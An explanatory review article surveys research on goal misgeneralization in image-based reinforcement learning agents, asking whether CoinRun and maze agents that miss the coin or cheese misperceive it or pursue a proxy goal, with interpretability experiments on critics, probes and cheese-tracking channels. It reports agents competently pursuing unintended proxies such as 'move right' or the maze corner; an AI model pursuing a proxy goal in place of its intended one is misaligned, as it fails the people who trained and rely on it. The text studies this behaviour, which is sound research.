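# Failures of visual reinforcement learning agents that are neither clearly perceptual nor clearly goal-directed

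## What separates a perceptual failure from a wrong goal, and where does the line blur?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action it takes in an environment. Over many attempts, the agent takes the actions that led to high rewards more often. Some agents take images as input, such as a video game screen or the view from a robot's camera. These agents can do well in training and then fail in a new setting. Researchers commonly explain such a failure by saying either that the agent misread the scene or that it read the scene correctly but pursued the wrong goal.

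Some failures fit neither explanation well. An agent may detect its target but hardly act on it, chase an object that shares only the target's colour, or move skilfully without reaching any destination. Most of the experiments that showed these patterns date from 2019 to 2023 and used small networks that play simple games. Researchers drew similar distinctions for other kinds of agent in 2025 and 2026.

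### Learning from reward, acting from images

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual formal description of reinforcement learning. In a maze game, the state, s, is everything true of the game at one moment, including the layout of the walls and the positions of the player and the cheese. The agent chooses an action, a, such as a step to the left. A transition function, T(s′ | s, a), describes the environment's dynamics by giving the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, R, assigns a number to what happened. The policy turns what the agent observes into probabilities over actions, and training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for a little less. With a discount factor of 0.999, a common setting in the games below, a reward 100 steps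 away is worth about 90 percent of the same reward one step away, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry.

An agent that acts from images never receives the state directly, so Kirk and colleagues include an observation function, φ, which turns the state into what the agent receives. In a video game, φ is the code that draws the screen. Two games can have the same dynamics and rewards and differ only in φ, for example if a designer repaints the walls.

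In the original experiments, the policy is a convolutional neural network that takes in a 64 by 64 pixel image with red, green and blue channels, or 12,288 numbers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across the grids it receives and computes new grids of activations, called network channels, which may respond to an edge, a patch of colour or a whole object. The last layers turn these activations into a probability for each action. A second output, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come but does not choose actions. During training, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic estimated and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

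Such a network receives no labels for what is in the picture, such as cheese or a wall. Reward shapes both the filters that pick out an object and the later weights that turn its presence into movement, and the design sets no boundary between recognising an object and pursuing it. This is much of why it is hard to separate a perceptual failure from a wrong goal.

The games come from Procgen, a suite of 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite to test how well agents play levels they have not seen. An algorithm generates a practically endless supply of levels. In the standard test, the agent trains on a limited set of levels and then plays new ones from the same generator. An out-of-distribution test is harder because the agent must play, without further training, levels that differ systematically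 from any the generator produced in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested agents outside their training distribution in two games, CoinRun and Maze. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts at the far left of a level and must dodge saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end generally ran past it to the end of the level when the coin was placed at random. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese in mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. In a further variant, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. These agents had typically trained on 100,000 levels, so memorising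 a few layouts cannot explain the results.

### Two definitions of a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call what happened goal misgeneralization. In their verbal definition it occurs when an agent, deployed out of distribution, gets little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". The reward it trained on is the intended objective, and the one it appears to optimise is its behavioral objective. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. In CoinRun the two are easy to tell apart by eye. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, and an agent that misses the coin and reaches the end of the level has misgeneralized its goal. (They also give a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed at all.)

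*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition meant to cover learning systems of every kind. It provisionally defines a model as capable of a task in some setting if the model needs only a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to perform the task well there. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, one can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting, the model be capable of the intended goal but its behaviour be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The model need not represent any goal or want to pursue one.

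The two definitions can disagree about perceptual failures. Suppose a CoinRun agent's network represents coins only when they are beside the end wall, and the agent runs expertly to the end of every level. By the verbal definition of Langosco and colleagues, this is goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts capably and appears to optimise something else. Shah and colleagues would first ask whether brief tuning could make it fetch a coin in mid-level. If the network had to learn to detect such coins nearly from scratch, brief tuning would not be enough, and they would class the case as a capability failure. Their classification therefore depends on how much retraining the agent would need.

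Recent papers have mostly kept the distinction between goals and capabilities. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as competent behaviour toward unintended goals on out-of-distribution inputs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise separates acting capably in new situations from pursuing the goal the designer intended. Neither formulation has a separate category for misreading the scene.

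### Where does seeing belong?

Discussions of whether a failure comes from a wrong goal or something else usually conflate two distinctions, one between goals and capabilities and the other between goals and perception. The first depends on whether the agent still acts competently. To draw the second, we need to know whether the agent's internal representation of the scene is correct. These questions differ because an agent can misperceive a good deal and still act competently. For example, a driver who misreads a road sign may still drive skillfully to the wrong town.

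Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". In the notation above, capabilities go with T and goals with R, so neither covers φ, the link between world and image. This omission is easy to miss when a game draws its objects reliably, but not every game does. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the Maze picture from 512 by 512 pixels to the 64 by 64 that the agent receives made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time, and gems about a fifth of the time. When a line disappears before the image reaches the network, the failure is clearly perceptual, and the agent may still have learned the dynamics and the reward perfectly well.

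The same gap shows up in agents that plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains the distinction with an agent that has a learned transition model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. Improving the transition model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, better prediction may only make the agent plan more competently toward the wrong thing. This is a good argument for distinguishing goals from capabilities. But PlaNet, which the paper then uses as an illustration, also has a third learned model, which builds a representation of the current state from past observations. If that model encoded a square with cheese on it as bare floor, the agent would go past the cheese even if its transition and reward models were accurate.

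The line is unclear even in the founding authors' own examples. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate capability failure with an agent whose observations they corrupt by changing the image's contrast. Shah and colleagues flip an agent's view upside down, and when it gets stuck near the top of the map, they call this capability misgeneralization. Both interventions change only φ. Yet the introduction to the paper by Langosco and colleagues illustrates goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new position and so competently goes to the wrong place. Failing to recognise a coin also seems to be a perceptual failure.

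One can reconcile these verdicts, because both groups classify a failure by the competence that remains. An agent's orderly behaviour collapses when the corruption covers the whole image, but the agent still runs and jumps as before when it misses a single object. The groups have a reason to classify this way, since an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing can do more damage than one that flails, whatever the cause. But "goal misgeneralization" then applies whether or not the agent perceived the intended target. Langosco and colleagues even list "observation ambiguity", their name for the choice between gem and line, among its varieties. Shah and colleagues go further and include image classifiers. On their reading, a classifier that separates wolves from huskies by the snow in the background has the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. For a system that only recognizes things,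 the distinction between misperceiving and pursuing the wrong thing no longer applies.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, approached the line between the two failures from the perceptual side. They kept a game's dynamics fixed and varied only what the agent observed, combining features that carry over to every level with features peculiar to one level. They were motivated by an agent trained on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog. Maps of the pixels that most affected its output highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, which advances as the player does. An agent trained on the scoreboard alone still reached a reward of 5,000, the point at which they stopped training. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to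 1,250 for another. The flaw lies entirely in how the agent uses its observations, yet Song and colleagues describe it as an agent mistakenly correlating reward with spurious features. The timer is what later work calls a proxy, a feature that correlates with reward during training but not afterwards, and people now use the same word when they describe misplaced goals.

The same ambiguity appears in the newest experiments, which use richer environments. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), an agent trained end to end succeeded in 94 percent of attempts in its training house. Success fell to 58 percent when only the goal object's appearance changed, and to 59 percent when only the surface materials changed. The paper attributes the drop with the new goal object to the agent having tied goal recognition to one particular drawn object.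 A success rate cannot show whether such an agent fails to recognise the new object as its goal, or recognises it but has learned to go to the old one.

A single error can also cause failures of both capability and goal selection. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose their own targets and then judge whether they can reach them. It accepts the division into goals and capabilities as a sensible abstraction of behaviour. But an agent with false beliefs about which targets it can reach misjudges its own abilities and is also more likely to favour a bad target. Correcting those beliefs reduces both kinds of failure.

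### Detect, weigh, find a route

*Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of an agent that combines vision and language to play Pac-Man, sorts failures into perception, memory and decision. The Procgen agents discussed here decide from the current frame alone, so we can leave out memory, but splitting decision in two is useful. Suppose an agent in a maze does three things: it detects the objects and their positions, weighs the objects against one another, and finds a route to the one it gives the most weight.

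Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a maze, with cheese to the left and the maze's upper right corner to the right. If it detects both and gives the cheese a weight of 3 and the corner a weight of 1, it turns left. With the weights reversed, it turns right, and that is a wrong goal. If it has the original weights but fails to detect the cheese, it also turns right, and that is a perceptual failure. If it detects and weighs everything correctly but then walks into a wall, that is a capability failure. Cobbe and colleagues say that success in their games depends mainly on identifying the important objects and making the right movements, which covers detection and route-finding. The weights matter little in the original Maze because it has only one thing worth reaching. The weights do matter once an experimenter moves the cheese away from the corner or puts two candidate targets in the same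 maze.

The sketch is a descriptive aid, and a trained network doesn't have to contain any of its steps. It might have learned a more direct rule, such as "yellow up and to the left, so go up and left", that combines detecting and weighing in one operation. Engineers can build an agent with a separate module for each step, but the Procgen agents are not built that way. The sketch still helps describe what is odd about the three borderline patterns.

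Undervaluing here means representing the target correctly but giving it too little influence on action. In the fork example, the network represents the cheese some way down the left-hand passage, but the mouse turns right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that behaves like this in some mazes. About halfway through the network, the activations of 11 of the 128 channels follow the position of the cheese, so detection seems to work, at least at that depth. But "wrong goal" is not quite right either, because the cheese does influence the network's choices. The same network goes to the cheese in many other mazes, and more readily when the cheese is close to the fork.

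The second pattern is pursuit of an object that shares the target's colour. An agent trained to reach a yellow line finds a yellow gem in one passage and a red line in another, and goes to the gem. On one reading, the agent fails at detection and mistakes the gem for the line it was trained to find. On another, it can tell the gem from the line but gives weight to yellowness. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this behaviour, in a simplified maze, to the colour channel each agent had learned to use to detect the line. Yellow consists of red and green with no blue, so an agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a pure red line on a black background, while a yellow gem appears as bright as the yellow line did. This looks like a perceptual failure, but it also describes exactly what the agent pursues, which is whatever is bright in the green channel.

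Partly competent wandering is movement that is better than random but does not reliably end at any identifiable goal. For example, a mouse might follow the corridors without bumping into walls, pass the turning to the cheese, and stop in a passage that leads to neither the cheese nor the upper right corner. Mini and colleagues mention in a footnote that their network ends up at neither place in certain mazes. Brown and Young, whose agents choose between two objects in a maze, record a separate outcome for episodes that hit the 200-step limit before the agent reaches either one. In such cases route-finding seems partly intact, and there is no obvious object that the agent could have weighted most heavily.

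Averages can make wandering look more common than it is. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5 by 5 mazes, a trained agent takes 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random one takes 96. An agent that averages 50 may be fully competent in most mazes and stuck in a few, rather than half competent in all of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that such an agent could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this in practice.

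## Does the CoinRun agent see the coin it runs past?

The CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin to the end of the level is the best-known example of an agent with a wrong goal. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, reports that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely". But an agent whose network failed to register the coin would also run past it. Several groups have since tested such agents. Their results are hard to combine, partly because the groups measured different parts of the network.

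### Three meanings of "undervaluing"

If the network does represent a coin in the middle of a level, a natural description is that the agent undervalues the coin, which could mean three different things.

The critic's estimate of future reward might be the same whether or not a coin is in view. One can check this by comparing its outputs on images with and without a coin. The comparison isn't direct evidence about how the agent acts, because the critic doesn't choose actions.

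The policy might give the coin too little influence on action, which is undervaluing in the strict sense. Showing this requires evidence that the network represents where the coin is, since otherwise the failure is perceptual. It also requires evidence that adding or removing the coin changes the action probabilities too little in places where fetching the coin requires a different move. A coin directly in the agent's path can't test this, because an agent that runs right will collect it anyway.

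Finally, the agent's internal signal for the coin might be too weak to outweigh the other signals that affect its movement. The later layers could be able to steer towards a coin, but the activations that mark a coin in the middle of a level could be much smaller than those that mark one beside the end wall. To test this, one could measure the activations in both places, raise the weak ones to the strength found beside the wall, and see whether the agent changes course.

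A weak signal and a small weight can produce identical behaviour. Suppose moving right has a score of 3, and the coin adds its activation times a weight to the score for turning back. An activation of 1 with a weight of 1 adds 1, as does an activation of 0.2 with a weight of 5, so the agent runs right in both cases. In most convolutional networks, doubling a channel's activations and halving the weights applied to them also leaves every output unchanged. A signal can therefore be weak only relative to the same channel's signal in some reference situation. The obvious reference is a coin at the end wall, where the agent encountered coins in training.

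### What the critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its average value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They concluded that the critic assigns high value to the proxy, the end of the level, instead of the coin.

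This is unsurprising because the critic was trained to predict reward in levels where the coin and the end wall always appeared together. Once its estimate depended on the wall, the coin added almost no information.

The result is good evidence that the critic undervalues the coin on average, though effects in opposite directions could cancel across images. It is not evidence that the network sees the coin, because a critic that detects the coin but gives it no weight would produce the same flat comparison as one that never detects it.

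Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps to find out which parts of the image raised the critic's estimate near the end of a level. For each pixel, they computed the gradient of the critic's output, which is roughly how much the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and occasionally highlighted the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The signs of the gradients were hard to interpret (for example, saws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate), so the group used only the gradients' sizes. They acknowledged that the coin might still somewhat affect the critic's estimate.

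*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied another CoinRun network, explains how such maps can mislead. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Because coins and long walls always appear there together, one network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would make the same predictions throughout training, but if the coin appeared alone in mid-level, the first network's estimate would rise by 1 point and the second's by 3. A third network might add 2 points for the wall and nothing for the coin. Of the three, this one best matches the 950 images.

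Comparing images with and without a coin is therefore more informative than a gradient map. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite a 2019 paper by Atrey and colleagues for the point that such maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour and that researchers should also run experiments that change the scene.

### The actor does not follow the critic

If the critic's estimates described the agent's goal, the agent should go to the end wall and stay there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept moving right through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the agent didn't stay there. Langosco and colleagues describe the policy's proxy as "move right" and the critic's as "move to the wall".

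The policy and the critic's estimate can disagree because the estimate is not an input to the policy. The actor, which outputs the policy, shares its convolutional layers with the critic, but each has its own final layers. The critic affects the policy only during training. If its estimate is 0.90 before a step to the right and 0.92 after it, the algorithm makes that step slightly more probable in similar scenes. Many such updates can produce a policy that moves right almost everywhere. Successful training episodes ended at the coin, so the policy never had to learn what to do beyond it. An estimate that peaks at the wall and a policy of moving right are both consistent with the training levels.

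More recent work suggests that actors and critics tend to keep different information when they have separate networks. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared Procgen agents that had separate actor and critic networks with agents that used a shared one. Compared with the shared representation, the critic's carried 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in and 48 percent less about which action it had just taken. The actor's carried 20 percent less about the level and 23 percent more about the action. Garcin and colleagues illustrate the reason with an inspector on an assembly line, who only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act correctly, but also needs to know how many parts are left to predict future reward.

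The CoinRun agent's actor and critic share layers, which limits how far they can diverge, but the same reasoning applies. The actor can collect the coin in training by running right and dodging obstacles, without representing the coin. The critic can use anything that marks the end of the level.

The critic and the policy can therefore get different labels. The critic undervalues the coin, because it gives a high value to the end of the level and no extra value to the coin. That label doesn't automatically apply to the policy, because the permeable wall shows that the critic's ratings do not predict where the agent goes. The policy might also undervalue the coin, or it might lack any usable signal that the coin is there.

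### Would a blind agent miss the coin as often?

An agent that runs to the right through a level will hit many coins by accident. To learn whether seeing the coin makes any difference, we need to know how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Langosco and colleagues included a baseline with an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, and agents trained with some randomly placed coins missed it less often still. If the baseline is right, a visible coin has some influence on these agents, so it is too strong to say that they ignore it.

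It is uncertain how much the coin influences the agent, but later results suggest very little. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained the standard agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A policy that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one of their examples, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the coin, because the random policy ignores the coin and also moves less skilfully. They also report that one of the original paper's authors confirmed that the two groups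 had used different baselines.

Shah and colleagues isolated that effect by testing the same agent with the coin visible and invisible. Its average reward was nearly identical in both conditions across ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. They concluded that the agent gets its coins by running into them by chance on the way to the end of the level. This appears to conflict with Langosco and colleagues' result.

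The agents differed in ways that might explain the conflict. Shah and colleagues used another training algorithm, gave their agent a memory, and trained it on about 100 million levels instead of 100,000. The groups also reported different quantities. Langosco and colleagues counted an agent as missing the coin if it reached the end of the level without it, and counted deaths separately. An agent that died more often near visible coins would therefore be counted as missing fewer of them, even if it collected no more coins and its average reward did not rise. So a visible coin may have had a small effect on one group's agents and almost none on the other's.

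The effect, if real, could have a cause other than attraction to the coin. If the policy reacts to a coin somewhat as it reacts to an obstacle, it may jump more often near coins and land on a few of them.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal definition of intention to the agents of Shah and colleagues. Roughly, an agent runs to the end of a level in order to get the coin only if it would behave differently if the coin were guaranteed anyway. The standard agent would still run to the end, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places would change its behaviour, so it meets the definition. This is a sensible test of what the running is for, but its yes-or-no result cannot show a slight pull towards the coin. The result is also the same for an agent that cannot detect the coin and one that detects it but runs past.

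### A CoinRun network with a coin detector

Hilton and colleagues looked for the coin inside an agent's network, which none of these tests does. The agent had trained for around 2 billion steps with the coin in its usual place. They ran a few thousand frames through the network and used a standard factorisation method to find the main patterns of activation in the third of its five convolutional layers. Several patterns matched objects in the game: one responded strongly to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. A network can therefore learn to detect coins even when running right would be enough to collect them.

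That network's critic seems to have used the coin too. Its estimated chance of success once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. Hilton and colleagues traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which the network had mistaken for a coin.

According to their picture of the coin detector, coins never appeared in the left half of the image during training. The game keeps the player in the centre, so a coin that the agent has already passed is in that half. Convolutional filters are the same at every position, so the detector may well respond there too. But the first dense layer after the convolutions has separate weights for each position, and those for the left half were never trained on a coin. The network could detect the coin behind the agent and still have no learned connection that turns the signal into a step back. This is an inference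 from the network's design that nobody seems to have tested, but it would fit the behaviour of the agent that Armstrong and colleagues saw jumping against the wall.

To check that the features affected behaviour, Hilton and colleagues edited the network by hand. For buzzsaws, they changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer received the part of each activation vector that lies along the direction corresponding to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while other failures hardly changed. The same edit for left-moving enemies raised the failures they caused from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. The features clearly affected behaviour, but the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the unedited agent failed on them in 32.20 percent of levels when they were invisible.

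Hilton and colleagues call the edited agents blind, but the third layer still responds to a saw exactly as before. The edit changes only how the next layer uses that response. Judging by the third layer, the agent represents the saw but undervalues it. In later layers, the response to the saw has mostly disappeared, so the agent seems not to see it. Even when we know exactly what changed in the network, whether we call the failure blindness or undervaluing depends on where in the network we draw the line between detecting the saw and weighing it.

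They made no such edit for coins. On ordinary levels, the edit might have revealed little, because an agent that runs right reaches the coin whether or not it can detect it.

This network also differed from the one Langosco and colleagues tested. It had five convolutional layers, partly to make it easier to interpret, and it trained for ten times as many steps on an older version of the game. Hilton and colleagues found that with the more usual 12 layers, features that identify objects tend to spread over several layers and mix with other features. Langosco and colleagues' agent used the more usual design, so a coin detector might be harder to find in it.

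The researchers who moved the coin also ran Hilton's published network in their altered game, and it too ran past the coin to the end of the level. The altered game is drawn a little differently from the one this network trained on, so its coin detector may not have worked there, and the result doesn't establish that a network can detect the coin and still run past it. When the researchers looked for features in the new frames, they found several that responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground, and none that picked out coins regardless of context. They considered this inconclusive.

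### The missing measurement

For the agent that runs past the coin, we lack a measurement of whether the layers that feed its policy carry the coin's position when the coin is in mid-level, and whether the policy uses that information.

The usual tool for the first half is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some fact about the scene from the activations of a finished, frozen network. If a probe could locate the coin from the agent's activations, that would be evidence that they contain the coin's location. The test needs controls, because a capable probe might compute the location itself rather than read it from the activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, uses very small linear probes and compares them with probes that receive the raw image. *A Model of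 Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes another control from work on a board-game network, where similar probes failed on a network with random weights. For CoinRun, the probe should also work on coins far from the end wall, because otherwise it could score well by locating the wall.

A successful probe would still not show that the policy uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this with two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read objects' positions from the networks' hidden states, and shifting those states along the probes' directions changed the networks' predictions accordingly. These networks predict what happens next in a game rather than choose actions, but the method would carry over to a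 policy.

In CoinRun, the experimenter would pause the game with the coin one jump behind the agent or on a platform above its path. If a well-controlled probe could not find the coin at any layer, that would favour a perceptual failure. If the probe found the coin but the signal was weaker than for a coin at the end wall, the experimenter could raise it to its end-wall strength. If the agent then went for the coin, the original signal would have been too weak. If the signal was already at full strength and erasing it barely changed the action probabilities, the policy would be undervaluing the coin in the strict sense. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is a better-documented case, because they had already found channels in it that track the cheese's position.

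## Does the maze agent lose sight of the cheese or lose interest in it?

The CoinRun agent could collect every coin in training without detecting any of them. By contrast, the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained with cheese on a random free square in the 5 by 5 region at the top right of the maze, so the mouse still had to find the cheese after reaching that region. The network must therefore have learned to detect cheese in at least that part of the image. This does not explain why the mouse sometimes passes by cheese that lies elsewhere.

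Langosco and colleagues trained this network as one of 15 that differ in the size of the region where the cheese could appear, from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15. It has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. After 200 million training steps, it reached the cheese in nearly every episode. The 1 by 1 network is a useful comparison because its cheese always lay in the corner square, so, like the CoinRun agent, it never needed to make a detour in training. Alex Turner (2023) reports in *Maze-Solving Agents* that this network never makes a detour for cheese.

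The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner start out the same, then split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and we can't tell from the maze which of the two attracts the mouse.

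### What predicts the turn

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time.

They then tried to predict the outcome with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the maze's features into a probability. Three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4 percent: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The greater any of these distances, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese. Because features of the maze predict the outcome, they concluded that the network pursues different goals in different contexts rather than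 picking one at random.

The three distances are not equally important, as the accuracy without each of them shows.

| Distances used to predict the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

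The distance between the cheese and the corner accounts for most of the predictive power. Two mazes in the post that preceded the paper illustrate this. In one, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse would detour four squares on its way to the top right to pick up cheese. In the other, the cheese was near the start, and the mouse would not detour two squares for it, even though this cheese was closer to its route by either measure of distance.

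### Three explanations for the effect of distance

The network receives an image of the whole maze at every step, so the mouse never has to move closer to bring the cheese into view. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps. They inferred that the pursuit of cheese is "perceptually activated" by visual closeness. Other explanations are possible, including that the network learned to discount distant rewards or that it registers distant cheese only weakly.

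Although the training algorithm discounts future rewards, discounting does not easily explain why straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the agent's choice. An agent that discounts by time should care only about the number of steps. It should value cheese ten steps away along a straight corridor the same as cheese ten steps away around a wall, although the second may be much closer in a straight line. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) use this argument in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent* against a model in which the agent assigns separate fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts both. The discount is also small. At the usual factor of 0.999, 20 extra steps reduce a reward's value by about 2 percent, which would change the choice only if the two values were already nearly equal.

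Grietzer and Turner describe a more elaborate model that fits the observed behavior better. In it, the agent gets some value on every turn for being near the corner and a bonus for reaching the cheese, but does not account for the episode ending when it reaches the cheese. Such an agent would go to the cheese more often when it is few steps away and when it is close to the corner, which are the two best-supported effects. Grietzer and Turner doubt that the model would predict behavior in individual mazes well, but they did not test it.

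The argument against discounting also depends on the straight-line effect being real, and the evidence for that is too thin to justify the term "perceptually activated". The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Removing the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the first batch of mazes. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer and Turner found that removing it did not lower accuracy. They call the evidence for the effect weak and add that Turner would no longer make it a headline result. When Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, including this one, the coefficient was zero for three and had the wrong sign for a fourth, though each regression used only about 550 mazes.

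The evidence for an effect of the number of steps is stronger, because the group also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became less likely to take the first step towards the cheese. The first step is a better measure of the mouse's preference than how often it gets the cheese, which would fall on longer paths even if the preference never changed. The policy samples its actions at random from its probabilities, so a longer path gives it more chances to make an error. If each step has a 98 percent chance of being right, the mouse completes 5 steps without an error 90 percent of the time, but 30 steps only 55 percent of the time.

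Weak registration of the cheese is harder to rule out. Convolutional filters are the same everywhere, so the mouse's distance shouldn't affect whether the network detects the cheese at the cheese's own position. But each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so information about the cheese spreads a limited distance per layer. Mini and colleagues note that halfway through the network, cheese in one corner of the image can affect only part of the grid. The network might detect distant cheese well but lose much of the signal before it can affect the mouse's next move. Distance would then affect the mouse's behaviour even if it had no goal that becomes active when the cheese is near, and the regressions cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

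The mouse did not take the cheese near the start, although it was only two squares off the mouse's route. Neither fading signals nor simple discounting can easily explain this, so something about the cheese's position relative to the corner has to matter.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Each channel in the layer that contains the 11 cheese-tracking channels is a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found the 11 by eye, moving the cheese around and looking for channels in which a patch of positive activation moved with it. In channel 55, which they studied most closely, the activation is usually around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere.

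To test whether these 11 channels affect what the mouse does, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, even if the walls are different. If the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved there.

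Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11 percent when they matched. The difference is good evidence that the later layers use the cheese's location. The changes that occurred when the locations matched indicate that these channels also carry other information that affects behaviour.

In a separate control analysis of 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square. Replacing the activations of the 11 cheese-tracking channels changed the probabilities by an average of 0.88 percent when the cheese locations matched and 1.26 percent when they were random. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the averages were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. As they had predicted, the cheese's location matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, but the effect is weaker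 than they expected. Even when the locations match, replacing these channels changes the probabilities more than replacing the others. They suspect that the channels they picked have an unusually large influence on behaviour. Averaging over every square may also hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

The mouse treats the replacement activations much as it treats real cheese and ignores them in the same places, which bears directly on why it passes the cheese by. When the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that location. When they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, it usually went to the top right instead.

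Readers of the original post disagreed about whether such a channel encodes a belief about the cheese or part of a motive to seek it. On either view, the network represents where the cheese is.

### Steering with a single activation

If the channels guide the mouse, editing them should redirect it. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. In many mazes the mouse then went to the corresponding place, even when the real cheese was elsewhere.

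The edit often failed for targets far from the route between the start and the top right corner, and in some mazes the mouse's most probable path did not change. One member of the group made an offhand estimate that, in the largest mazes, editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time.

To measure this more carefully, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path from the start to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along it:

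P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

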